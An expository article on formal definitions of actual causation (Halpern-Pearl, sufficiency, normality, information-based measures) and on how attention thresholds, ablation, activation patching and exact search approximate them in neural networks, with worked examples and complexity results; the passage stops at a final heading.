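# How well counterfactual and attention-based tests approximate actual causation in neural networks

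## What an actual cause is, and what it means to test for one in a network

An actual cause is an event that brought about a particular outcome on a particular occasion. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, contrasts the general claim that smoking causes lung cancer with the claim that thirty years of heavy smoking gave a man named David cancer last year. The second claim is about actual causation, and it can be false even if the first is true, since something else may have made David ill. The distinction matters most after the fact, when people want to know whom or what to hold responsible. Philosophers and lawyers worked on actual causation long before computer scientists did. Since about 2000, the computer scientists Judea Pearl and Joseph Halpern, and many others after them, have defined it formally.

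People who study artificial neural networks often look for actual causes. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many numerical weights adjusted by training, and nobody wrote down the reasons for any one output. Researchers may want to know which word in a prompt led a language model to its answer, or, when a network that predicts the motion of objects shows one ball veering off, which other ball hit it. Checking a formal definition of actual causation takes a search that grows exponentially with the number of variables, as Strobel, Azeem and Leue (2026) point out in *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs*, so most researchers use a proxy test, a computable test that stands in for the definition. One common proxy, thresholded attention, counts an input as a cause when the network's "attention" on it, a number between 0 and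 1, exceeds a chosen value. Another, counterfactual difference, counts a variable as a cause when replacing its value changes the network's output by more than a chosen amount. How well either test approximates actual causation depends on what the definition requires.

### Variables, equations and interventions

The formal definitions start from a structural causal model, which is a set of variables with an equation for each that determines its value from the values of the others. Halpern uses the example of a forest fire. Let L be 1 if lightning strikes and 0 if not, let MD be 1 if an arsonist drops a match, and let FF be 1 if the forest burns. If either source of fire is enough, the equation is FF = L ∨ MD, where ∨ means "or". If the wood is so wet that it takes both, the equation is FF = L ∧ MD, where ∧ means "and". The factors that determine the weather and the arsonist's mood are exogenous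 variables, meaning that their values are set outside the model. A full setting of the exogenous variables is called a context. The models relevant here contain no loops, so a context determines the values of all the other variables, which can be computed by solving the equations in order.

The equals sign works in only one direction. *Graded Causation and Defaults* (Halpern and Hitchcock, 2013) compares it to assignment in a programming language. A dropped match makes FF equal to 1, but a fire that starts in some other way does not make the arsonist drop a match.

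An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value by replacing its equation with a constant and recomputing everything downstream. *Pearl on Actual Causation* (Hitchcock, 2021) illustrates this with a short chain in which Suzy throws a rock, the rock flies, it hits a window, and the window breaks. If we set "it hits" to 0, the window stays whole, but Suzy still threw the rock and it still flew. Someone who merely heard that the rock had not hit the window might conclude that Suzy never threw it. An intervention doesn't support that inference, because it leaves everything upstream unchanged.

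A model of this kind gives the result of every possible intervention, but someone still has to decide which patterns of results make something an actual cause. Hitchcock describes actual causation as an overlay on a more basic skeleton of causal structure.

### The but-for test and where it breaks

Courts have long tested for causes by imagining one event changed, letting everything else follow, and seeing whether the outcome changes. Formally, X = x is a but-for cause of Y = y if both are true in the actual context and setting X to some other value x′ makes Y differ from y. In the wet forest, removing either the lightning or the match prevents the fire, so the test correctly identifies each as a cause.

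Now Suzy and a second child, Billy, both throw rocks at a bottle. The rocks hit at the same instant, and either would have been enough to shatter it. We can write this as BS = ST ∨ BT, where ST is Suzy's throw, BT is Billy's and BS is the bottle's shattering. The bottle would still shatter if either throw were removed, so by the but-for test neither throw was a cause and the bottle broke without one. This is called overdetermination, in which two or more events occur together and each is sufficient for the outcome.

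Suppose Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle with equally good aim, but Suzy's arrives a moment sooner and breaks it before Billy's gets there. This is a case of preemption, in which one event produces the outcome and so stops a backup that would otherwise have produced it. Almost everyone judges that Suzy broke the bottle and Billy did not. Under the but-for test, however, neither throw counts as a cause, again because the bottle would have broken without it. Hitchcock traces this objection to a 1925 law-review article.

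Preemption also comes in an early form, in which Billy waits to see whether Suzy throws and throws only if she does not, so that BT = ¬ST (¬ means "not"). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* distinguishes the two forms by whether the backup drops out before or after the effect happens. Networks have something like the early form, since some components of language models compensate when an experimenter disables another.

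In 1973, the philosopher David Lewis proposed fixing the but-for test by counting one event as a cause of another if a chain of events links them and each step passes the test. This works for early preemption. The flight of Suzy's rock depends on her throw, and the breaking depends on the flight, because Billy would already have stood down if the rock had vanished in mid-air. The fix fails when both children throw, because no intermediate event completes such a chain. It also counts some events as causes that people would not. If Suzy throws a rock at a window and Billy leaps up and blocks it, her throw made him block and his block kept the window whole, so on Lewis's account her throw caused the window to stay intact.

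### The modified Halpern-Pearl definition

Halpern and Pearl kept the but-for test and changed the conditions under which one applies it. Their definition went through versions in 2001 and 2005, and Halpern published a simpler one in 2015, now usually called the modified Halpern-Pearl definition. Let X be one variable or several, with actual values x. Then X = x is an actual cause of an outcome, in a given model and context, if three conditions hold:

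- AC1 (fact): X = x and the outcome both actually happened.
- AC2 (change under a contingency): there are other values x′ for X, and a set W of other variables, such that setting X to x′ while holding W at its actual values makes the outcome fail.
- AC3 (minimality): no smaller part of X satisfies AC1 and AC2.

The set W is the contingency, which some papers call the witness set. It may be empty, and then AC2 is the but-for test, so every but-for cause is an actual cause. AC3 rejects candidate causes that contain unnecessary parts. Without it, if dropping a cigarette caused a fire, then dropping a cigarette and sneezing would also count as a cause.

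Suppose Y = A ∧ B, and A and B are both 1, so Y is 1. Setting either A or B to 0 makes Y 0, and no other variable needs to be held fixed. A and B are therefore each a cause of Y, and AC3, the minimality condition, excludes the pair as a further cause.

Suppose Y = A ∨ B and both inputs are 1. Setting A to 0 leaves Y at 1 because B is still 1. B is the only other variable that could be held fixed, and holding it at its actual value of 1 changes nothing, so A fails the test. By symmetry, so does B. Setting both to 0 changes Y to 0, and no smaller set does, so the pair {A = 1, B = 1} is a cause, while each member is only part of one. A proxy test that changes one variable at a time can therefore never find the pair. The problem is worse for larger groups. If a candidate wins an election by 17 votes to 2, reversing the result takes eight switched votes, so the causes are sets of eight voters,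 and a search that tries voters one at a time finds none of them.

The case in which Suzy hits first needs two more variables, SH for "Suzy's rock hits" and BH for "Billy's rock hits the intact bottle". The equations are

SH = ST
BH = BT ∧ ¬SH
BS = SH ∨ BH

Both children throw (ST = 1, BT = 1), so Suzy hits the bottle (SH = 1), Billy does not (BH = 0), and the bottle shatters (BS = 1). If we set ST to 0 and hold nothing else fixed, SH becomes 0, BH becomes 1, and the bottle still shatters. If we also hold BH at its actual value of 0, then SH and BH are both 0, so BS = 0 ∨ 0 = 0 and the bottle survives. AC2 therefore holds, and Suzy's throw is a cause by itself. Billy's throw is not, because setting BT to 0 leaves SH at 1 and the bottle still shatters, whichever other variables we hold at their actual values. Nor is his throw part of a larger cause, because any set that includes it and changes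 the outcome contains a smaller set that does so without it.

Halpern's reasoning for allowing only actual values is close to everyday argument. To show that Suzy broke the bottle, people point out that her rock hit it and Billy's did not.

The verdict depends on the model including SH and BH. Without them, the equation becomes BS = ST ∨ BT, and the story becomes a case of overdetermination in which Suzy and Billy have the same causal status. Halpern's dry-forest example shows that adding variables can also change the verdict. Suppose the model includes variables for the ways the fire could have come about (lightning alone, match alone, both together), and the fire depends on those. If we hold "match alone" at its actual value of 0 and remove the lightning, there is no fire, so lightning is now a cause rather than only part of one. Whether something is an actual cause therefore depends on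 the choice of variables. In a neural network, the variables can be single units, groups of units or whole layers, and the same output may have different causes at each of these levels.

The 2005 version gives a different answer on OR because it lets the contingency take values that never occurred. To test the lightning, suppose the arsonist had not dropped the match. The fire then depends on the lightning, so the lightning is a cause by itself, and by the same reasoning so is the match. But one could also suppose that Suzy had not thrown, which would make Billy's throw a cause, so the 2005 version adds a clause to prevent this. With the candidate cause at its actual value, the outcome must still occur even if one imposes only part of the contingency and resets any of the remaining variables to their actual values. Billy's throw fails this clause because, if Suzy does not throw and BH is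 reset to its actual value of 0, the bottle stays whole even though Billy throws.

Halpern proves that anything that is part of a cause under the 2015 definition is a cause under the 2005 one. The converse fails, and sometimes the extra causes look wrong. For example, a lamp has three switches, each with positions −1, 0 and 1, and lights when at least two switches are in the same position. Switch A is at 1, and B and C are both at −1, so A seems to make no difference. But the 2005 definition lets us suppose that B had been at 1. The lamp would then be on with A at 1 and off with A at 0, so A counts as a cause. The 2015 definition rules this out because B was not actually at 1.

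The modified definition has problems of its own. Suppose a switch S sends current through one of two circuits, C1 = S and C2 = ¬S, and a light is on if either circuit is live, Y = C1 ∨ C2. The light is on whatever the switch does, and most people would say that the switch determined only which circuit lit it. But suppose S is 1, so C2 is 0. If C2 is held at 0 and S is set to 0, the light goes out, so the modified definition counts the switch as a cause. *Productive Actual Causation* (Lee and Bareinboim, 2026) points out that the same step that lets the definition count Suzy as a cause also makes it count the switch as one. The paper's own definition permits holding only those variables that changing the candidate leaves unaffected, which excludes C2, and adds requirements on the route from cause to effect. *Actual Causation* (Andreas and Günther, 2022) does not use contingencies. Its test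 deletes information about what happened until the model no longer determines whether the effect occurs, and then checks whether the candidate brings it about.

Hitchcock thinks that no definition so far captures every judgment people make, and that perhaps none will. The modified definition is still the natural reference point because it is precise and widely used. But when a proxy test rejects a switch as a cause, its result differs from the definition's but matches most people's judgment, so it would be odd to count that result against the test.

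### Weak and direct sufficiency

On an older view, a cause is a necessary element of a set of conditions sufficient for the effect. *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (Beckers, 2021) examines what "sufficient" could mean in a structural causal model, and two of its definitions matter here. A setting is weakly sufficient for an outcome if the outcome follows when we impose the setting and leave every other variable to its own equation. It is directly sufficient if the outcome follows whatever values we force on all the other variables.

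Weak and direct sufficiency differ in a chain where A = X and Y = A. Setting X to 1 is weakly sufficient for Y = 1, because A then becomes 1 and so does Y. It is not directly sufficient, because forcing A to 0 would make Y 0 even with X set to 1. Beckers proves that if direct sufficiency were the standard, only a variable's parents, the variables in its own equation, could be its causes, which is too narrow for a general definition. Strong sufficiency lies between the two and allows a chain of directly sufficient steps. The definition Beckers ultimately recommends uses strong sufficiency.

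Beckers also proves that, for outcomes of the form Y = y, the modified Halpern-Pearl definition is equivalent to one based on weak sufficiency in the actual context. Under that definition, the cause and the contingency together suffice for the outcome, but they no longer suffice if the cause is given some other value. The 2001 and 2005 Halpern-Pearl definitions match none of the twelve definitions that Beckers constructs.

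An experimenter who changes one component and lets the later layers recompute is testing for weak sufficiency. To test for direct sufficiency, the experimenter would have to check whether the output stays the same no matter what every other component does, and few components would pass. In a network where each layer takes its input only from the layer below, only components in the last hidden layer could meet the direct standard, so no word in a prompt could count as a cause of the output.

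### The Queen of England and the flowers

Someone neglected to water a bed of flowers, and the flowers withered. The Queen of England did not water them either. If she had, they would have lived, so her omission is a but-for cause and satisfies AC1, AC2 and AC3 with no other variables held fixed. The same is true of everyone else who could have watered them. *Automated Discovery of Functional Actual Causes in Complex Environments* (Chuck, Vaidyanathan et al., 2024) uses this example to show how permissive the standard definitions are, since hardly anyone would accept the verdict even though it is technically correct.

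The usual remedy is normality, the idea that far-fetched alternatives should not count when assigning causes. Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, proposed combining the theory of causality with a theory of defaults, and Halpern and Hitchcock developed the proposal. They rank worlds, meaning complete assignments of values to the model's variables, by how normal they are. They then add to AC2 the condition that the world used to show that X made a difference, in which the outcome fails, must be at least as normal as the actual world. The ranking can be partial, so two worlds may be incomparable.

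Their flower case has one equation, D = H × (1 − W), where H is hot weather, W is the neighbour's watering and D is the death of the flowers. In fact H = 1, W = 0 and D = 1. To test whether the weather is a cause, we compare what happened with a world where H = 0, in which it stays cool and the flowers live. To test the neighbour's failure to water, we compare it with a world where W = 1, in which she waters the flowers and they live. If she had no reason to water them, that second world is less normal than what happened, so it is excluded and only the weather counts as a cause. If she had promised to water them, a world in which she does so is at least as normal as the actual one, so her omission is also a cause. By the same test, the Queen's failure to water the flowers is not a cause, because she made no promise.

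People do seem to reason this way. Halpern and Hitchcock describe an experiment by Joshua Knobe and Ben Fraser in which a professor and an administrative assistant each take a pen from a receptionist's desk, the pens run out, and the receptionist cannot take a message. Both people play the same role in the equation for the missing pens, but only assistants were allowed to take them. On a scale from −3 to 3, participants gave an average of 2.2 to the statement that the professor caused the problem and −1.2 to the same statement about the assistant. A replication by other researchers, on a scale from 1 to 7, found a smaller gap, 4.05 against 2.51.

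Normality therefore comes from outside the equations. Two situations can have identical equations and different causes, so no procedure that examines only the equations, or only a network's weights, can distinguish them. Somebody has to supply the normality ranking, which Chuck and colleagues consider impractical to do by hand in large environments with continuous quantities. Their alternative, functional actual cause, involves finding states in which a variable makes no difference to the outcome.

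### Attention, ablation and patching

Many current networks, including nearly all language models, are transformers. A transformer splits its input into pieces. For text, these are words or parts of words, called tokens, and for a scene, there is sometimes one piece per object. The transformer keeps a vector, or list of numbers, for each piece, and each layer updates these vectors. The components that carry information from one piece to another are called attention heads, and a large model has thousands of them.

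A head first multiplies each piece's vector by three matrices of learned weights, which gives every piece a query, a key and a value. The score between piece i and piece j is the dot product of i's query and j's key, divided by the square root of their dimension d:

s_ij = (q_i · k_j) / √d

A function called softmax then turns the scores for piece i into positive weights that add up to 1:

a_ij = exp(s_ij) / Σ_k exp(s_ik)

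The head's output at i is the sum of the values, each multiplied by its weight:

o_i = Σ_j a_ij v_j

The network multiplies this result by one more matrix and adds the product to the vector at i. Researchers call the weight a_ij the attention on piece j.

An attention weight measures how much of a value gets through, but not what the value contains or what later layers do with the output, so a threshold on the weight doesn't account for either. For example, suppose three pieces have scores of 2, 1 and 0, which softmax turns into weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and their values are the single numbers 0, 4 and 1. The output is then about 1.07. The first piece gets two thirds of the attention but adds nothing to the sum. Deleting it still changes the output, because softmax redistributes its weight to the other two pieces. Their weights become about 0.73 and 0.27, and the output rises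 to about 3.19. If all three values were 4, deleting any one piece would leave the output at exactly 4.

Ablation is more direct. The experimenter removes a component's contribution by replacing its activation (the numbers it produces on a given input) with zero, its average over many inputs, or its value on another input, and then runs the rest of the network. In causal-model terms, this is an intervention on one variable, and comparing the output before and after is a but-for test. Like other but-for tests, it can miss redundant causes. If two heads supply the same information and one is enough, ablating either one alone leaves the output unchanged. The choice of replacement also makes normality relevant again. If a head never produces values close to zero in ordinary use, zeroing it puts it in an abnormal state, and the damage to the output may come more from that abnormality than from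 losing the information the head carried.

Activation patching replaces an activation with one from another run. For example, a researcher runs a language model on "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and records every activation. The researcher then runs the model on "The Colosseum is in the city of", replaces one attention head's activation with the one from the Eiffel run, and measures how far the output moves from Rome towards Paris. Copying in the other direction shows how far the output moves from Paris towards Rome.

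The direction of copying matters. Suppose components A and B are both 1 in the original run and both 0 in the contrasting run. If the output is A ∨ B, copying A's 0 into the original run changes nothing, because B is still 1, but copying A's 1 into the contrasting run switches the output on. If the output is A ∧ B, copying A's 0 into the original run switches the output off, but copying A's 1 into the contrasting run changes nothing. Only copying into the original run is a but-for test of what happened there. Copying into the contrasting run tests whether A's activity would have been enough under different circumstances, so a component can pass one test and fail the other without an error in either.

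An experimenter can also reproduce a contingency. To show that Suzy's throw was a cause, we held BH at 0 while changing ST. In a network, the experimenter can likewise change one component while freezing chosen others at their activations from the original run, so that no backup can respond. Freezing does not help when two components were both active all along, so the experimenter has to change them together.

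### Two systems, two questions

A network can play one of two roles in a causal question. In the first, it is a learned model of some part of the world, and the question is about the world, such as which ball hit which or whose rock broke the bottle. Chuck and colleagues work on questions of this kind. In one of their examples, the effect is the position of a block that a robot has pushed, and they use the network to find out what that position depended on.

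The network may also be the causal system itself, with its own output as the effect. An ordinary feed-forward network fits the definition of a structural causal model exactly. The input is the context, the activations are the variables, the arithmetic of the layers gives the equations, and nothing loops back. Researchers have to argue for the equations in a model of a forest fire, but they can run a network's equations directly and check any counterfactual by setting the activations and computing the result. The work of Strobel and colleagues combines both cases. They take a network's prediction, such as a risk score for a loan applicant, as the effect, and look for its causes among the applicant's features. These features also have causal relations of their own. For example, high expenses can produce a negative cashflow before the network sees either.

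A test can correctly identify what caused a network's output but be wrong about what caused the event the network predicts. Suppose we train a network on many cases, using only data on who threw and whether the bottle broke. It will learn that the bottle breaks if Suzy or Billy throws (BS = ST ∨ BT), and it will predict perfectly. When both throw and Suzy's rock hits first, an exact application of the modified definition to this network finds that the two throws jointly caused its output. That is true of the network, but in the world Suzy's throw was the cause. No better test on the same network could recover this, because the network received no data about whose rock hit.

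The opposite error is just as easy to make. A network that forecasts the paths of two balls might place 90% of its attention on the ball that struck the other, yet use no information from it, because it computes the struck ball's new path from that ball's own change of speed. Thresholding the attention would then correctly identify which ball caused the change in path, but it would be wrong to conclude that the forecast depended on that ball.

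## Computing actual causes exactly in small networks

Anyone who has a network's weights can, in principle, find the actual causes of an output by trying every possibility, but the number of possibilities grows exponentially with the number of variables. Under the modified Halpern-Pearl definition, each variable takes one of three roles: we change it as part of the candidate cause, hold it at its actual value as part of the contingency, or let it follow its own equation. With n Boolean variables, each either 0 or 1, there are 3ⁿ ways to assign these roles. We can skip the 2ⁿ assignments that change nothing, which leaves 211 cases to check for 5 variables, about 2.3 × 10¹³ for 28, and about 5 × 10⁴⁷ for 100.

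### A loan application with five features

Strobel and colleagues illustrate the search with a bank that uses a network to estimate the risk that a loan applicant will default. The network produces a score between 0 and 1, and the bank treats 0.5 or more as high risk. The inputs are five Boolean features: high income (X1), negative cashflow (X2), high expenses (X3), unsecured exposure (X4) and a guarantor (X5). Income and the guarantor depend only on factors outside the model. The other features follow these equations:

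X3 = X1 ⊕ U3
X2 = (X3 ∧ ¬X1) ⊕ U2
X4 = (X2 ∧ ¬X5) ⊕ U4

The symbol ⊕ means "exclusive or", which gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Each U is an exogenous variable that represents everything the model leaves out. When U is 1, it flips the result of the rule before it, and when U is 0, the result is unchanged.

One applicant has a high income and no guarantor, with U3 = 0 and U2 = U4 = 1. High income brings high expenses, so X3 is 1. The cashflow rule predicts no problem, but U2 reverses it, so X2 is 1. The exposure rule predicts 1, but U4 reverses it, so X4 is 0. The five features, in order, are (1, 1, 1, 0, 0). The network scores this applicant 0.66, and the bank labels them high risk.

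High expenses are a but-for cause of the label. If we set X3 to 0, the equations leave the other inputs unchanged, and the score falls to 0.41. Removing negative cashflow by setting X2 to 0 also changes X4, because the reversed rule gives this applicant unsecured exposure, and the score stays at 0.5 or above. If we hold X4 at its actual value of 0 while changing X2, the score drops below 0.5. Negative cashflow is therefore an actual cause with {X4} as its contingency, though a but-for test would miss it.

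No contingency makes income, exposure or the guarantor a cause on its own. Of the 26 larger sets of features, 22 contain X2 or X3, so minimality rules them out without any computation. The other four fail the test, so X2 and X3 are the label's only causes.

A second applicant shows why the equations between the features matter. This person has high expenses, unsecured exposure and a guarantor, but no high income or negative cashflow, and the bank again labels them high risk. The lack of a high income is a cause by itself. U3 is 1 for this applicant, so giving them a high income also removes the high expenses, and the two changes together bring the score below 0.5. If we ignore the equations and treat the features as independent, no single feature is a cause. Instead we get three pairs (income and expenses, income and exposure, expenses and exposure), and we can no longer see that changing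 income alone would have been enough.

### Testing many contingencies at once

Strobel and colleagues avoid checking contingencies one at a time by putting limits on the score for whole groups of them. They fix a candidate cause at its changed value and leave the roles of the other variables undecided. Each undecided variable then has an interval that covers both the value its equation would give and its actual value. To push intervals through the logical equations, they replace the logic with arithmetic that agrees with it at 0 and 1:

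NOT a = 1 − a
a AND b = ab
a OR b = a + b − ab
a XOR b = a + b − 2ab

They then carry the intervals through the network layer by layer. For instance, if a and b both lie between 0 and 1, the output of a unit that computes max(0, 2a − b) must lie between 0 and 2. The last layer gives lower and upper bounds on the score that hold for every contingency in the group.

If the lower bound is at least 0.5, no contingency in the group can change the label, and the algorithm discards the group. If the upper bound is below 0.5, every contingency in the group changes the label, so the candidate passes. Otherwise, the algorithm picks an undecided variable and splits the group in two, with the variable following its equation in one half and keeping its actual value in the other. It then repeats these checks on each half, a method known as branch and bound.

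For the first applicant, changing the guarantor gives bounds of 0.35 and 0.83, which are inconclusive because they fall on either side of 0.5. Only exposure depends on the guarantor, so one split on X4 leaves two definite inputs, and both score at least 0.5. The lower bound of 0.35 was therefore too low. Interval arithmetic lets quantities vary separately even when they move together, so its bounds may be too wide but are never too narrow. Loose bounds slow the algorithm down without making its answer wrong. Strobel and colleagues prove that the algorithm returns exactly the actual causes, with a smallest contingency for each.

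In the worst case, though, the algorithm visits about twice as many states as exhaustive search, and each visit takes more computation than one run of the network. It saves time only by discarding large groups early, which depends heavily on where it splits. Splitting on the variable with the widest interval settled an average of 51.2% of the undecided variables each time the algorithm discarded a group. The six other rules tested settled between 3.7% and 16.9%.

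### How far exact search reaches

To measure the limits of exact computation, Strobel and colleagues generated random causal models in which each variable was an AND or an OR of earlier ones, with some inputs negated. For each model they trained a network with 480 hidden units that took all the variables as input. The outcome to explain was the output being within 0.3 of its actual value, on a scale of roughly 0 to 1. They ran nine cases at each size and stopped any run after 180 seconds.

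They compared branch and bound with exhaustive search, an integer linear program that encodes the definition, and a heuristic method from *Searching for Actual Causes* (2025). At each step, the heuristic method keeps only the counterfactual situations in which the outcome is closest to disappearing, so it can miss causes.

| Method | Largest size at which all runs finished | Size from which all runs timed out |
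|---|---|---|
| Branch and bound | 28 variables | 34 variables |
| Exhaustive search | 20 variables | 22 variables |
| Heuristic search | 12 variables | 16 variables |
| Integer linear program | none tested | 10 variables |

At 20 variables, branch and bound took a median of 5.8 seconds and exhaustive search took 92. At 28 variables, where the search space reaches 2.3 × 10¹³ pairs of causes and contingencies, branch and bound took 34.5 seconds. The difficulty comes from the number of variables that might be causes, and the size of the network hardly mattered. With ten causal variables, the median stayed between 3.8 and 4.4 seconds as the number of hidden units rose from 96 to 8,160.

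Among the 115 completed runs, 68.7% had more than one minimal cause, 13.0% had exactly one and 18.3% had none. In a run with no causes, no possible input moves the output by more than 0.3, because any input can be reached by changing some variables and holding the rest fixed. Of the 10,885 causes found, only 52 (0.5%) consisted of a single variable, and 40.6% had more than eight. An experimenter who changed one input at a time in these models would therefore have missed nearly everything the definition counts as a cause, although the total gives most weight to the runs with the most causes and a shift of 0.3 is a demanding threshold.

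*Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* (Woydt, Kersting and colleagues, 2026) describes a different exact method, which works backwards from the outcome. It finds which values of the outcome's parents are compatible with the outcome not happening, then which values of their parents, and so on up the graph. It can then test a candidate and its contingency by looking for a matching combination in the stored set, without trying alternative values in turn. This helps when variables have more than two values, a case that the branch-and-bound algorithm does not cover. Memory limits the method because each additional Boolean variable doubles the number of combinations to store. On a machine with 32 gigabytes, it finished all 390 test cases of up to 15 variables but ran out of memory at 16.

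### Food assistance and inputs that depend on each other

Strobel and colleagues also tried their algorithm on a real decision. The US Department of Agriculture re-investigates a sample of households in the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program to see how often officials made mistakes. The researchers trained a network on records of these reviews to predict which cases contain an error, then looked for what caused the network to flag each case it flagged.

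The network takes 20 Boolean features. Ten, such as whether the household has an elderly member, come directly from the records. The other ten follow from the first ten under federal regulations. For example, having an elderly or disabled member raises the limit on the assets a household may own from $2,750 to $4,250. Only 11 distinct profiles appeared among the flagged households in the test data. The algorithm found all the causes for each profile in a median of 4.6 seconds, compared with 43.2 seconds for exhaustive search.

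With the rules in place, a profile had a median of 23 causes, about a third of them single features. When the researchers removed the rules and treated all 20 features as independent, the median rose to 50. They then repeated the change for each of the 1,118 causes found without the rules, this time letting the derived features respond. For 167 of these causes (14.9%), the change no longer removed the flag, and the researchers call them spurious.

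That check is stricter than the definition, which allows a contingency to include all the other variables. Holding them all at their actual values reproduces exactly the change tested in the model without rules. All 167 therefore still satisfy AC2, so each either is an actual cause or contains a smaller one. Negative cashflow in the loan example is likewise an actual cause, although changing it has no effect on the label once exposure responds. The 14.9% is the share of explanations that name a change that would not have worked if the rest of the household's record had adjusted. It is not an error rate against the definition, but someone who wants to act on an explanation needs to know it.

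Many of the causes that the independent model finds are too large to meet the definition. On the random models, ignoring the dependencies produced 59% more causes but recovered only a third of the true minimal ones. About three quarters of the causes it found were larger than necessary, because the equations would have let a smaller change spread to the other variables.

The network was right 62.8% of the time, only slightly better than the 60.3% it would have scored by always giving the more common answer. We can still find what caused its output, but because its predictions are weak, we can learn little from those causes about why an official made a mistake on a particular household's case.

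The method is fast, but it needs Boolean inputs and a causal model supplied in advance. The food-assistance model already simplifies the regulations by leaving out deductions and state waivers. The method also looks for causes only among the inputs. The algorithm uses the network's hidden units in its calculation but never treats them as candidate causes, and the same would be true of attention heads. Exhaustive search over a hundred heads, each either on or off, would bring back the earlier figure of 5 × 10⁴⁷.

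### Why a fast general method is unlikely

A problem is in the complexity class NP if every "yes" answer has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. AC2 is in NP because a contingency and some alternative values prove a "yes" answer, and checking them takes one run of the model. AC3, the minimality condition, is in co-NP, the class of problems whose "no" answers have such proofs. Here the proof is a smaller set that already satisfies AC2.

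Halpern shows that testing AC2 is NP-complete and testing AC3 is co-NP-complete, where "complete" means at least as hard as anything else in the class. Testing the whole definition is complete for D₁ᴾ, the class of problems that combine one question in NP with one in co-NP. No known method for such problems avoids exponential running time in the worst case.

Identifying causes is even harder under the earlier versions of the definition, except for the 2001 version with Boolean variables. The extra clause in the 2005 version must hold for every part of the contingency, so a proof that something is a cause must cover all those parts, and a computer can no longer check it quickly. In *The Computational Complexity of Structure-Based Causality*, Aleksandrowicz, Chockler and colleagues (2014) determined the complexity class for the 2005 version. They also report an earlier result by Thomas Eiter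 and Thomas Lukasiewicz for the 2001 version, under which a cause is always a single variable.

| Version of the definition | Difficulty of checking one candidate |
|---|---|
| 2001, Boolean variables | NP-complete |
| 2001, any variables | Σ₂ᴾ-complete |
| 2005 | D₂ᴾ-complete |
| 2015 (modified) | D₁ᴾ-complete |

The class Σ₂ᴾ covers questions of the form "is there a choice such that, whatever else we choose, the result holds?", and D₂ᴾ covers checks that one such question has the answer yes and another has the answer no. Halpern's restriction to actual values therefore made the definition simpler to state and easier to check.

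These results concern a single candidate cause. Listing all causes can take exponential time because there can be so many. In the election won by 17 votes to 2, every set of eight votes for the winner is a cause, so there are 24,310 causes.

Although the search is hard in the worst case, some causal models have a structure that makes it easy. Lee and Bareinboim's algorithm for their own definition takes time that grows only polynomially with the number of variables, provided that no equation has many inputs and no causal chain is long. On random Boolean models with at most three inputs per equation, it handled 20 variables in under a second, while their test of the modified Halpern-Pearl definition exceeded a ten-second limit beyond about 12 variables. Their algorithm's advantage shrank as equations gained more inputs. This makes it less suited to neural networks, where a unit commonly takes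 input from every unit in the layer below. The networks in Strobel and colleagues' main experiment had layers of up to 256 units.

Some disputes about actual causes would remain even with unlimited computing. Lee and Bareinboim show that preemption and switching can differ only in how one models them. Suppose a model of the rock-throwing story has only Suzy's throw X, Billy's readiness B and the broken bottle Y, with Y = X ∨ (B ∧ ¬X). When Billy is ready, this reduces to Y = X ∨ ¬X, which is also the equation for a light that comes on whichever way someone sets a switch. If a definition doesn't count the switch as a cause of the light, it can't count Suzy's throw as a cause of the broken bottle either. Adding variables for whose rock hit the bottle distinguishes the two stories.

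The choice of outcome variable can have the same effect. In another of their examples, Alice and Bob both send a file to a server that keeps only the first one to arrive. If the outcome is "Alice's file is on the server", a plain but-for test counts Alice's request as a cause but not Bob's. If the outcome is only "there is a file on the server", the case is one of overdetermination.

The choice of definition matters for network components that have backups. Suppose a second component becomes active only when the first fails, and then fully compensates for it. Lee and Bareinboim treat this arrangement as a switch, so their definition would not count the first component as a cause of the output, but the modified Halpern-Pearl definition would.

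### A criterion based on information

Albantakis, Marshall and colleagues (2019), in *What Caused What?*, define actual causes without contingencies. Their account grew out of integrated information theory, a theory of consciousness that measures how strongly the parts of a system constrain one another. They consider a system of discrete elements at two successive moments, such as two layers of a small neural network. They average over all the states the earlier elements could have been in, whereas a Halpern-Pearl test needs one contingency that reveals a dependence.

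For an outcome y in a single element, the strength of a set of earlier events x as its cause is

α(x, y) = log₂ [ p(x | y) / p(x) ]

Here p(x) is the probability of x when all earlier states are equally likely, and p(x | y) is its probability among the states that lead to y. The base-2 logarithm gives the result in bits. The actual cause is the set with the greatest strength, or a smaller part of that set if it is equally strong. When the outcome involves several elements, the calculation also compares the whole with its parts to check that the events are not just separate causes of separate effects.

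An AND gate outputs 1 in only one of its four input states, when inputs A and B are both 1, so p(A = 1, B = 1 | y) is 1, while p(A = 1, B = 1) is 1/4. The strength of the pair is log₂ 4, or 2 bits. For A alone, the probabilities are 1 and 1/2, which gives 1 bit. The pair is stronger, so the two inputs together are the cause.

For an OR gate with both inputs at 1, three input states produce an output of 1. A is 1 in two of them, so its strength is log₂ [(2/3) / (1/2)], or about 0.415 bits. Both inputs are 1 in only one of the three, so the pair's strength is log₂ [(1/3) / (1/4)], also about 0.415 bits. Since A alone is as strong as the pair, the smaller set is preferred. But B is just as strong as A, so the cause is one input or the other, and the measure does not determine which.

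| Gate, with both inputs at 1 | Modified Halpern-Pearl definition | Albantakis and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| AND | each input is a cause by itself | both inputs together, 2 bits |
| OR | both inputs together | either input alone, 0.415 bits |

The verdicts are exactly reversed, which follows from Bayes' rule. The ratio p(x | y) / p(x) equals p(y | x) / p(y), so it is largest when x guarantees the outcome whatever the other inputs do. In a deterministic system, the measure therefore identifies a smallest set of inputs that is directly sufficient for the outcome, whereas the Halpern-Pearl definition identifies a smallest set whose change would undo it. In the 17–2 election, eight voters must switch to undo the result, but ten votes are needed to guarantee it. Similarly, in the loan example, expenses and cashflow are each a cause of the high-risk label, but Strobel and colleagues note that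 only the two together guarantee it.

Both verdicts are valid, but a researcher has to know which one an experiment is meant to approximate. Copying activations into the contrasting run is the direction of activation patching that comes closer to the sufficiency Albantakis and colleagues measure, although it tests only one state of the other components instead of every possible state.

The account by Albantakis and colleagues averages over 2ⁿ states for n Boolean inputs, so it too is practical only for small systems. They deliberately treat every state as equally likely, including states that never arise in use, so that the result reflects the mechanism and not which states its surroundings tend to produce. For a language model, though, nearly all those states would correspond to no sensible text. The method also works one step at a time. Applied across several steps, it ignores what happened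 in between, which is the information needed to tell whose rock hit the bottle.

### Sampling in place of searching

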